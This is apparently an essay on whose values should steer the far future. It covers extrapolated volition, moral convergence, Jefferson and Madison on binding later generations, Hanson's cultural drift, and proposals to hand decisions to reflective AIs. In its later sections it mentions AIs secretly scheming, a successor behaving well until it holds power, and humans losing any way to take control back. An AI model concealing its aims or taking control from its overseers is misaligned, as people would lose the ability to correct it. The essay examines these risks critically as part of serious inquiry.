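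Reflection might also leave most people with terrible values. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people are nice at heart, and that the other 80% vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since none of the voters will be a victim. He admits that his proposal allows this. He refuses to include a bill of rights, because that would put the programmers' judgement above everyone else's, but he would let them switch the machine off, or let a single "Last Judge" look at the result and approve or reject it. Arbital suggests a more elaborate check, in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could serve as a veto on a horrible result. A second attempt would then leave out whatever parts of people would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power.

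These safeguards make sense, but they depend on somebody's judgement that the result is horrible. The founder could build a similar safeguard into her fund by telling the trustees to follow humanity's considered wishes unless the result would have appalled her. That takes less confidence in her own judgement than full control does, because she only has to recognise a disaster and doesn't have to know what would be best.

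### Who counts as everyone

Yudkowsky's reasons for including all of humanity seem to support including other beings too. Arbital's entry considers including all mammals, all thinking beings anywhere, and the dead. One reply is that if animals ought to have a say, humanity's extrapolated wishes will give them one, whereas including them from the start might be a mistake that can't be undone. Another is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. But as the entry concedes, the designers could use both arguments to exclude the rest of humanity and extrapolate only their own wishes.

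The remaining reason is mostly political, because living people can support the project or resent it, and animals and dead people can't. But very young children and uncontacted tribes have no power over the project either, and Arbital still includes them, partly because ignoring them would be unkind.

That kindness should probably extend beyond human beings. Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* that being nice includes giving some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. If a man woke up in a peaceful alien civilisation that used all its resources to make paperclips, Carlsmith thinks he should probably leave the aliens mostly alone, even though he likes fun much more than paperclips. Carlsmith would like us to be agents whom aliens wouldn't fear if they discovered they were about to create us. This is close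 to Yudkowsky's test, in which programmers should follow the advice they would give to terrorists. Extending that test to a wider group, perhaps people should follow the advice they would give to aliens.

Carlsmith rejects the view that we should aim only at satisfying everybody's preferences, partly because some agents are sadists. But if we discount agents because of what they want, we are using our own values to decide whose values count. The founder faces this problem as soon as she writes "humanity" into her charter, because the charter will then protect pigs only if enough humans would care about them after reflection.

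### Walking from the same spot

The proposal assumes that people's extrapolated wishes would overlap a good deal. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse doubt this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether, without obstacles such as an early lock-in, most people with power would come to the right view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. This is a demanding standard, because they also believe that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible.

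Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and freedom, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied desires matter will both pay for a hospital, but like Carlsmith's two kinds of utilitarian, they may disagree once everybody is healthy and rich. People may also agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon church's president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

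Besides, hardly anyone has reflected much yet. Two people who have walked only ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as an at least partly random walk. In the simplest model of this kind, two people take steps of equal length in independent random directions. After *n* steps, their typical distance apart (the root mean square) is √(2*n*) steps, which is about 4.5 after ten steps and 45 after a thousand.

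Now suppose that before each step, both also drift a tenth of the way towards the same landmark. Their typical distance apart then never rises above about 3.2 steps, however long they walk. So the picture alone doesn't show that reflection will drive people apart. That depends on whether something pulls them in the same direction, such as facts, shared feelings or moral truths, and how strongly. How close they need to be also matters. If a difference of one step is enough to ruin the future, drifting towards the landmark won't bring them close enough.

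Past moral progress might be a sign that moral views converge on the truth, since prevailing views about slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that modern values shaped the people judging this trend, so it's no surprise that they approve of it. The trend may also have causes that won't last. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial societies to prosper, they may stop spreading once human labour has no economic value. Reform also often came because the people who suffered organised and protested. Farmed animals can't do that, and factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Argument may still have contributed to the abolition of slavery, but a trend in opinion isn't good evidence of convergence on the truth unless we know what caused it.

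### With moral truths or without them

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths, people may not be moved by them, and if there are none, it's hard to see what would make people agree.

If moral realism is true, people with very good AI advisers might well come to believe the same moral truths. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the truth would strike most people as weird and would often conflict with what they already wanted to do. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong without feeling any reluctance to do it. If that is possible, everyone might accept the truth and ignore it, as people sometimes believe they ought to give to charity but don't. If it isn't possible, learning the truth would change what people want, so they might prefer not to learn it, which could be why people dislike lectures about giving.

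The most promising antirealist view for convergence is that what is good, relative to each person, is what that person would want after some ideal kind of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse list questions that such reflection would leave open. Two classical utilitarians could still disagree about which pleasures are best, like Carlsmith's imagined sects, and about what kinds of brain or machine produce pleasure most efficiently. People with other theories would have to agree on how to trade different goods against each other. People might not even reflect by the same rules, since some will give up an intuition for a simpler theory and others won't. Shared human preferences seem much too vague to settle all these questions the same way for everyone.

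A defender of convergence can answer this argument whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, a truth that seems alien at first needn't stay that way, because people who come to understand a reason sometimes come to care about it. Some people also want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. If there are no moral truths, the argument shows only that people's values are unlikely to match exactly. When Tom weighted joy and truth 60–40 and Nora weighted them equally, his choice was only 2% worse by her values, so they could disagree for ever without much harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse need the remaining differences to cause large losses, so their argument depends on the claim that very good futures are a narrow target.

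### What people have in common

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect agreement after reflection. Many quarrels come from different factual beliefs or mistakes in reasoning, so more knowledge and better thinking would reduce them. People might also disown some of the impulses that set them against each other. Hatreds tend to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while goodwill tends to add up. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes support each other. Even so, he thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everybody to find.

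MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the point about facts and expect advanced AI to help settle factual disputes. They are less sure that people will want to act on the conclusions they would reach after reflection. Suppose you're buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over anyone else. You'd probably still buy the present. Politicians likewise choose advisers who share their outlook and don't ask them whether it is wrong.

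This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts that people will in fact converge. Yudkowsky can partly avoid it, since his AI would act on what people would want after reflection, whether or not they ever reflect. But the AI would then sometimes overrule what they actually want, which he wouldn't allow a human helper to do. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper must accept Fred's decision.

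MacAskill and Moorhouse also question the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. If near-perfect agreement is necessary, they think human nature is too weak to produce it, so something in the world itself would have to, and that would affect other minds too. If value is less fragile, rougher agreement might be enough, and a shared human psychology could still produce much of it.

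### Billionaires and galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out an argument that great wealth might make people more altruistic even if reflection didn't. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. A second house adds less to the owner's comfort than the first did, but helping a second stranger may do as much good as helping the first. So we can expect people to spend a growing share of their money on others as they get richer.

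A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a woman values spending *c* million dollars on herself at ln *c*, the natural logarithm of *c*, and values each million she gives away at 0.1. The last million she spends on herself is worth about 1/*c* to her, which falls to 0.1 when *c* reaches 10. So she spends her first ten million on herself and gives away the rest. If she has 20 million, she gives away half, and if she has 10 billion, she gives away 99.9%.

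But the calculation assumes that her selfish wants run out. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, someone might want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items, or to have twice as many blissful copies of himself. If every extra million she spends on things like these is worth another 0.11 to her, she will give nothing away, however rich she becomes. Rich people might also give generously to causes that conflict with each other.

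Today's billionaires give away little of their wealth, which is weak evidence that people in a richer future won't spend most of their resources altruistically. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that return. The evidence is weak because people who become billionaires may be unusually fond of money, and some may plan to give most of it away later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundance to raise the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but they don't think it gives strong reason to expect that most resources will be spent that way or that altruists will agree on their aims.

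### MacAskill's estimate and the case for seeking power

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in the essay moved him closer to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. These are personal judgements that nobody can check. MacAskill and Moorhouse get more of their optimism from the possibility that people with different values will trade than from the hope that everyone will agree.

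Such a low figure may seem to mean that the founder should trust only herself. If other people won't come to share her values, perhaps she should get as much power as she can. The essay answers with a rough comparison. Suppose first that nobody's values converge, that you have a billionth of the world's power, and that the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. If you devoted your life to gaining power, you might multiply your share by a hundred, which would raise the future's value to a millionth of the maximum.

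Now suppose that the values of people, aliens and AIs would broadly converge. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of what is possible, raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point also adds a millionth of the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a dedicated person can add more than that. So someone who is unsure about convergence may do more good by acting as if it will happen. This isn't a reason to believe in convergence, and it wouldn't persuade someone who could realistically get a large share of the world's power.

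### Forty years of survey answers

Opinion surveys can show whether values have grown more alike as countries became richer and more connected, though not what people would want after long reflection. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries across seven rounds of the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. The 40 questions they used covered values such as whether divorce is justifiable and which qualities matter in children. For each question, they measured how much countries' average answers varied and whether that variation changed over time.

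Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most sharply on those about tolerance and obedience. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

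Countries joined the survey at different times, so newcomers with unusual values might have produced this result. Jackson and Medvedev checked this using only 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the world's typical values in both later decades than in the 1990s, but the 2000s and 2010s didn't differ significantly, so the divergence seems to have slowed. The trend was also small on average. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries grew more alike. The standardised association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend.

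Other work on the same survey seems to point towards convergence. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, values that favour personal freedom rose in almost all the countries sampled. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in the survey's sixth round, from 2011 to 2014. These results can fit with Jackson and Medvedev's, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, people's average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

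Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes per head throughout, so wealth alone doesn't explain the gap between their values. Hong Kong could still be changing in the same direction as Canada, but later. Not all such gaps have narrowed, though, as Pakistanis moved away from Australians on obedience. The World Values Survey's eighth round, dated 2024–2026, may show whether such gaps are closing.

Even clear divergence wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, though. A survey answer about divorce mixes values with beliefs about what divorce does to families, and most respondents haven't spent years thinking about the question. The data are mainly evidence against the hope that wealth and contact between cultures will produce agreement by themselves.

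### One person's possible endings

The founder might rely only on what she herself would want after reflection, since she would at least start from her own values. But as Grace suspected, reflection from that same starting point could lead her to very different conclusions. Carlsmith has explored this problem at length, although his best guess has been that a person's values are whatever an idealised version of that person would want.

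The order in which the founder learned things might affect her priorities, even if she ended up knowing the same facts. Reading the best arguments for animal rights before spending a year among poor farmers might leave her with different priorities than reading them afterwards. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Before reading it, the founder would call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. If her true values are whatever proper reflection would produce, she can't tell which description is right until she decides whether proper reflection includes reading the novel.

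She could let her present self decide how to reflect, but her present self may be torn about that too, or may choose a method that shields her favourite beliefs from evidence. She could instead use whatever method she would choose after reflecting properly, but that is circular, because almost any process that changed her values could leave her approving of it.

More intelligence doesn't clearly solve this. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who warns him that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead of a certain pattern of light whose appeal he can't understand. The larger mind may have discovered something wonderful or may have gone wrong, and he has no obvious way to tell which.

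Carlsmith still sees value in reflection. Nearly all the plausible versions of a person might agree about some things, such as not torturing cats, and he would treat these versions as advisers worth hearing. This fits with Yudkowsky's idea that forbidding something should take less agreement than requiring it. Where the versions disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose which to follow, and by choosing partly decides who she will be.

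The founder trusted only herself because other people might give up her values after reflection, but she might do the same. If she accepts that risk for herself, she needs a further reason to refuse it for others.

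## Letting successors decide by their own values

The founder could stop trying to work out what anyone would want after reflection and leave the fund to her successors, whatever they turn out to value, as the open draft of her charter does. People have defended this approach on two grounds. One is that the future belongs to those who will live in it, so the decision is theirs even if they make it badly. The other is that they will probably decide better than she would.

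### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from France in September 1789 to ask whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought nobody had raised the question before, though the historian Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, finds much of the letter commonplace for its time. Jefferson considered it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and benefit from what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argued that if a man could leave debts that his heirs had to pay from his land, he could spend several generations' income from it in his own lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

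Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's decisions could last. He first imagined people who all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could bind themselves for 34 years at the start, but for only one year at the age of 54. Real people are born and die every day, so he used a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon to work out how soon most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he wrote, enforcing that generation's laws, debts or constitution would be "an act of force, and not of right".

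Jefferson's rule would invalidate the fixed draft. Among the arrangements that living people may undo, he listed lands given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. He also considered the objection that later generations are free enough if they can repeal what they dislike. He answered that repeal takes an organised majority, and that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct it. A law that expires automatically ends without anyone having to overcome those obstacles.

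James Madison replied politely but sceptically to Thomas Jefferson in February 1790. He argued that a constitution that expired every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age, and that each expiry would encourage factions and might leave the country without a government. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones.

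Madison also objected on principle, arguing that the living receive from nature only the earth in its natural state. They owe the dead for any improvements they enjoy, and can settle that debt only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. Some public debts benefit the unborn as well as the living, as when a country borrows to fight off a conquest. Others may be mainly for posterity, as Madison thought was perhaps true of what the United States then owed. He held that the living shouldn't owe the dead more than the dead had advanced them, and admitted that few national debts would meet this test.

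Jefferson's rule also doesn't secure everybody's consent. A woman who turns 21 the day after a vote must live under the result for nearly 19 years without having agreed to it. Madison concluded that every society has to rely on tacit assent, which means counting people as consenting if they don't object.

The founder can use Madison's argument. Her fortune is an improvement that she leaves to the living, so trustees who accept it owe her something, but no more than she gave. If obeying the charter ever did more harm than the money did good, then under Madison's test they would no longer be bound by it.

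### What it costs to distrust a successor

A government can also use debt to constrain successors it disagrees with. In a model that the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson published in 1989, a conservative government wants low public spending and knows that a freer-spending one will replace it. If it borrows, its successor must repay the debt and has less to spend. Total spending ends up between the levels each government would have chosen. The conservatives borrow more than they would if they were staying in office, provided they are the more stubborn side, which roughly means that they mind missing their preferred level of spending more than their successors do.

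In 1990, Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini modelled a different disagreement, about what to spend money on. Each party borrows because it would rather pay for its own projects today than leave the money for its rival's. In the model, debt is higher when the parties disagree more and when the government is more likely to lose office.

A simple example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose a country has revenue of 100 in each of two terms and can borrow without interest. One party cares only about parks and the other only about roads. Each values a term at the square root of what the government spends on its own project. If the party governing first has a probability *p* of staying in office, it chooses its borrowing, *b*, to maximise √(100 + *b*) + *p*√(100 − *b*), so it borrows 100(1 − *p*²)/(1 + *p*²). The last column of the table compares the result with spending 100 in each term,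 assuming each party is equally likely to govern first.

| Chance of staying in office | Spent in the first term | Left for the second | Average loss to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | none |
| 50% | 160 | 40 | 5% |
| 25% | 188 | 12 | 14% |
| 10% | 198 | 2 | 23% |

Each party in the table does the best it can for its own project, but both would gain if they agreed, before knowing who would govern first, that every government must pay its own debts. Milder disagreement would also reduce borrowing. If the parks party got half as much satisfaction from its rival's term as from its own, then at even odds of re-election it would borrow 28 instead of 60.

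The founder can't borrow from her trustees, but she can spend the fund before they get it. If she has 200 to spend and sees an even chance that they'll share her values, the same formula gives 160 as the amount she should spend herself. If they do turn out to share her values, the money will have achieved 5% less than it could have. If she had put the chance at only one in ten, it would have achieved 23% less. The exact figures depend on the square root, but the loss here is fairly small unless her distrust is nearly total.

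### Lewis's conditioners

Debt limits what successors can do without changing what they want. The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that could also change what its successors want. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others, and especially earlier generations' power over later ones. Carlsmith quotes his description of "one dominant age", perhaps in the hundredth century, which has thrown off its ancestors' influence and can give its descendants whatever character it pleases. The last people to live would have wonderful machines, but the dominant age would have decided long before what they would want to do with them. Even in that age, only a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would do the choosing.

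Lewis accepted teaching people values that the teacher believes in. He compared it to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and contrasted it with a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who believes that it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son this, is passing on what he takes to be the truth. If he doesn't believe it but finds such sons useful, he is treating his son as the poultry-keeper treats his birds. Lewis thought that only an objective morality, binding on teacher and pupil alike, could keep the conditioners from being tyrants. Without it, he expected them to act for their own pleasure.

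Carlsmith finds the book philosophically sloppy in places and thinks Lewis won't properly face the possibility that no objective morality exists, but he takes the warning seriously. Even if everyone alive voted on the values of the future, they would be a tiny group compared with those who would have to live with the result. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, which extrapolates the wishes of people alive now.

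Wanting her trustees to care about suffering doesn't make the founder a poultry-keeper, because she believes that suffering matters and can tell them why. An antirealist founder could be just as honest about what she wants and where her wishes come from. A founder comes closer to what Lewis feared when she forbids amendment, because the trustees must then serve her purpose even if her reasons don't convince them.

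### Wrongs that past societies didn't notice

The philosopher Evan Williams gives a reason to doubt that the present generation would decide well. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) quotes his challenge to name one society, apart from our own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fight unnecessary wars or exploit foreigners, and approve of torture. Williams doubts that there is one, and is sure that there aren't many. Most people in those societies presumably thought they were living decently. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to get everything important right, so we are probably doing something terrible without noticing. Locking in our values now would make that mistake permanent.

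Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, offers the suffering of wild animals as a candidate. Nearly all creatures that can feel are wild animals, and most people have never thought about their suffering, rather than having considered and dismissed it.

A society can have good judgement and still fail this test. Suppose it faces ten moral questions on which a mistake would be grave, and has a 90% chance of being right about each, independently of the others. It has only a 35% chance of being right about all ten. The founder has better odds because she wants to fix only one principle. If she is 90% likely to be right about it, she has a 10% chance of making an error permanent. Many of the wrongs on Williams's list were also failures to care about somebody, and her principle extends concern to more creatures than most people's does. A rich man in 1700 who left his money irrevocably to the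 cause of freeing slaves would have been protecting an insight from his contemporaries.

Someone who thinks that values merely change can deny that those societies made mistakes. Even if they did, the argument gives limited support to the open draft, because her trustees will belong to another society in the same series and will probably have blind spots of their own. Williams's evidence therefore better supports letting each generation correct the last than giving any one generation the final say.

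### Hanson's unfamiliar descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of a changed future. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says that our ancestors would be horrified by our attitudes to religion, community and war. He expects our descendants to horrify us in the same way, with or without AI, and soon, because he thinks technology and the economy may be changing more than fifty times as fast within a century or so. He also expects AIs to inherit many human attitudes, since companies will build them to fill jobs and social roles that people have shaped. If both predictions are right, somebody who dreads AI descendants but not human ones is mostly favouring their own kind.

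We readily accept the changes that led to us but are much less sure about the ones that will follow. Hanson illustrates this double standard with the transporter from *Star Trek*, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a copy somewhere else. People divide about evenly on whether the person who steps out will be them. But if they imagine having just stepped out, everyone agrees that they were the person who stepped in.

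In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases Hanson's debates with several people who fear AI. Hanson told Grace that we choose what to become and should let our descendants do the same. Nobody in 1960 tried to restrict all future computers to designs that people then approved of, and he thinks doing so would have gone badly. He also asked how specific people should be about what they want to preserve. A man who loves one hip hop song might be content if only hip hop survived, or only music, or only some other skilled and expressive art. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value.

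Hanson's difficulty is real, but Grace still has something to preserve. She was fairly sure that she would get nothing she cared about from a world where a number in a ledger kept growing and nobody experienced anything. People can recognise that some futures are worthless even if they can't say exactly what separates those futures from the rest.

### Would the Greeks be glad?

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, separates two fears that Hanson wants to dismiss. One is that AIs would be more likely than future humans to kill people, seize their property or overthrow governments, and the other is that they would be more likely to create a future of almost no value. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have human values. He also doubts that laws and social pressure would still protect people if AIs held most of the physical power.

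Carlsmith finds Hanson's claim about human descendants more interesting. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad nobody made it want something else. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had left us alone.

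If somebody could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then he would plausibly have acted against his own deeper values by preventing its abolition. But Hanson doesn't think reasoning had much to do with how values changed, and he leaves open whether the ancients would approve of us even after hearing our side. If they wouldn't, they had good reason to interfere, since a change in values isn't an improvement just because the people it produces approve of it. By the same argument, we have good reason to interfere with how our successors' values change.

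In Lantz's paraphrase, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more hopeful, expecting that an ordinary ancient Greek would get over the shock and come to approve of most of our world. Hanson replied by listing things that might still bother the Greek, such as our neglect of his gods, our disrespect for elders and our putting romance before family.

Carlsmith doesn't think we should therefore dictate to the future. He wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, and he admits he is uncomfortable with controlling later people's values at all. But he denies that such control must amount to brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and you divert it to one that will create Bill instead, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind.

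His test undermines the claim that successors will decide better, but not Jefferson's claim that the decision is theirs. An ancient Greek who would never have approved of us might still have had no right to choose our values. But anyone who accepts Jefferson's claim should be willing to leave the future to people whose aims they would find dreadful even after hearing every argument.

### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

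Hanson no longer sounds relaxed about where values are going. In a 2024 talk that *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises, he said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem". He argues that many separate cultures once competed, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Over the past few centuries they have merged into far fewer, and with less famine and war, harmful customs are less likely to destroy them. Values therefore keep changing, but very little removes the changes that make a culture less likely to survive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as saying that he has lost his trust in a culture he deeply loved.

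In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson expects our civilisation to fall, probably to cultures like those the descendants of today's Amish and Haredi Jews might build. He argues that wealth and safety have let people return to the attitudes of ancient foragers, who settled things by talking and watched for anyone gaining dangerous power. He asked three AI language models to list cultural changes in the West over the past century and classify them. Of the changes they could classify, 89% moved towards forager attitudes. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose the changes and judged them. Hanson wants better institutions for forecasting the effects of policies, such as decision markets, and much more respect for what helps a culture last.

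Hanson still complains that people over-regulate AI, so he hasn't joined those who want to hold change back. He seems to trust competition between cultures more than anybody's judgement about values. In *Our Big Oops*, he tells readers who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive that lineages which die out can't achieve anything else either. The founder should take that seriously, since a fund that collapses in thirty years can't relieve suffering in the two hundred years after that. But survival isn't enough, because if her trustees spent nearly all the fund's income on attracting more donors, it might outlast every other charity and do very little good.

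### Christiano's good successors

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked the narrower question of which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want. He counts an unaligned AI as a good successor if he would rather put it in control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI.

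His argument that some would meet it starts from the golden rule. He would be uneasy if the people of Earth mistreated the inhabitants of another star system just because they had the power to, and we may be in the same position towards an AI we can't align. He then imagined a scheme that he called insane. People would simulate the evolution of a civilisation and test whether its members would hand over their own world to kind strangers rather than risk extinction. Only a civilisation that passed would be given control of our world. If every civilisation did this, the kind ones would swap worlds with each other and the selfish ones would gain nothing.

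Christiano distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether we should welcome its choices. It would be wrong to mistreat a conscious machine, but its capacity to suffer doesn't show that it would run the universe well. He also worried that companies would learn to make AIs that attract sympathy whether or not they deserve it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his suggestion that our successors might resemble an automated PepsiCo more than our children, spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

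That essay defends AIs with unfamiliar goals on utilitarian grounds. Such an AI might still get conscious satisfaction from achieving its goals, and a person's wish for a luxury watch is hardly nobler than a machine's wish for a paperclip. Few people try to maximize total happiness, so a future under human control might not contain more of it. This is a fair reply to people who assume unfamiliar goals are worthless. But Christiano thinks a successor's goals will affect the future much more than its feelings will. For example, an AI that enjoys making paperclips could fill a galaxy with objects that feel nothing.

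He guessed that good unaligned successors could recover about a quarter of the value that people would otherwise lose by failing at alignment, though he thought further work might move the figure to zero or above 90%. But he regarded them as a fallback, because people with an aligned AI could keep thinking about what is valuable and choose a successor later, an option they would lose by handing over control first.

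### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog wants the handover to AIs to be the main plan. AIs could become more virtuous than people, because designers can aim for virtue, which evolution didn't do. They could also be smarter, and fast enough to make decisions that may be needed before humans can debate them. Good advice from AIs wouldn't be enough, since even people who decide that eating meat is wrong usually keep eating it.

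The AIs would keep examining moral arguments rather than simply copy present human values, and they would follow the moral truth if there is one. If there isn't, they would act as a parliament of the views people would hold after reflection, with seats in proportion to support. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that, if moral truths exist, such a compromise would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody guided would achieve less than 10% of the value of the compromise. By these guesses, the unguided future would achieve less than 1% of the value of the best one. The case for a handover is weaker if value is less fragile than they imply.

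People should hand over most important decisions only when the AIs meet six conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming, either from their conduct when they could have misbehaved or from research into their inner workings.
2. They are good at philosophy, care about finding moral truths, and sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could help to judge this.
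3. They remain willing to revise their values and don't want to lock in the ones they have.
4. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly more intelligent than people before they receive most of them.
6. They have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and there has been a period when people and AIs made the major decisions together.

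The second condition is the hardest to check. If an AI reaches a moral view that no human holds, the philosophers have to decide whether it has discovered something or gone wrong, and they disagree with each other about much easier cases. They couldn't tell which it was from the AI's good record of running companies.

Against the objection that people would lose their say, Bentham's Bulldog argues that voters already leave decisions to representatives, that children can't vote, and that most future minds may be digital ones whom human rule would exclude. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that people could keep the solar system and let the AIs govern the rest of space. Governments could require AIs from rival companies to agree before acting, to prevent one company from building an AI that serves that company's interests.

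Some people fear that the AIs' conclusions would be alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will either stay much as they are, which would require a frightening kind of lock-in, or drift until they are alien anyway. This reply leaves out the difference between changes people can reverse and changes they can't. A society whose values drift slowly can sometimes notice that it dislikes the result and reverse the change.

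Humans could let AIs decide but keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which would only make him play worse. But ethics, unlike chess, has no clear result that shows who was right. A beginner's veto would also make more sense if Carlsen might be trying to lose, and a human veto would likewise make more sense if the AIs might have bad aims.

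### Taking back a handover

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handing over power is irreversible, but doubts that starting with human control is less risky, because AIs could hold power for a time and then give it back, just as people could hold it and then give it to AIs, and people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. I don't think the risks are equal. People who keep the power to decide this year can still hand it over next year, unless they do something to prevent it, but once they hand it over, they can get it back only if the new holders let them.

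Uncertainty about whether a successor is good is a reason to wait before handing over power, but only up to a point. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the successor is good. Handing over is worth 10 if it is and nothing if it isn't, and keeping control is worth 4. An immediate handover has an expected value of 6. If people first found out whether the successor was good, and handed over only if it was, the expected value would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, minus any loss from the delay. So waiting is better if that loss is less than 1.6 and people do learn the answer. They might learn nothing by waiting if the successor could behave perfectly until it had power.

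Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handover should include a legal process through which people could take back control, rather like a constitutional convention. Jefferson's doubts about repeal apply here too. People would have to organise against a government much cleverer than them, which could probably discourage them without breaking any rule. They would have less to do if the mandate lapsed after a fixed term unless they renewed it, but someone would still have to enforce its end. The founder could appoint each board of trustees for 19 years and count on a court to remove one that refused to leave, but people who had given the world to a more powerful successor would have no such court.

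## Dividing power so that no one's judgement is decisive

A court can remove one of the founder's trustees because the trustees don't hold all the power. The divided draft of her charter applies the same idea inside the fund by splitting control between two bodies. People who defend this approach look for rules that let people who keep disagreeing share a world without robbing or fighting each other. They don't have to settle whose values are right or whether people would ever agree.

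### Intruders and odd neighbours

Some people whose values differ from ours would kill us or take our property if they could. Others would only use their own property in ways we find pointless. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI tend to lump both together as having the wrong values, although ordinary morality treats them very differently. If five people break into your house to murder you, you may kill all five if there's no other way to survive. But if you are dying on the way to hospital and five people are standing in the road, you may not run them over, because they aren't attacking you.

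He uses "meddling preferences" to mean wishes about what other people do within their own sphere, such as their body, home or money. Utilitarians have many of them. If a man who watches bad television while drunk would get more pleasure from Mozart, then by utilitarian standards every hour he spends watching makes the world slightly worse. A liberal, meaning someone who wants people with different values to live together freely, can agree that Mozart would give him more pleasure and still think the choice is his own business.

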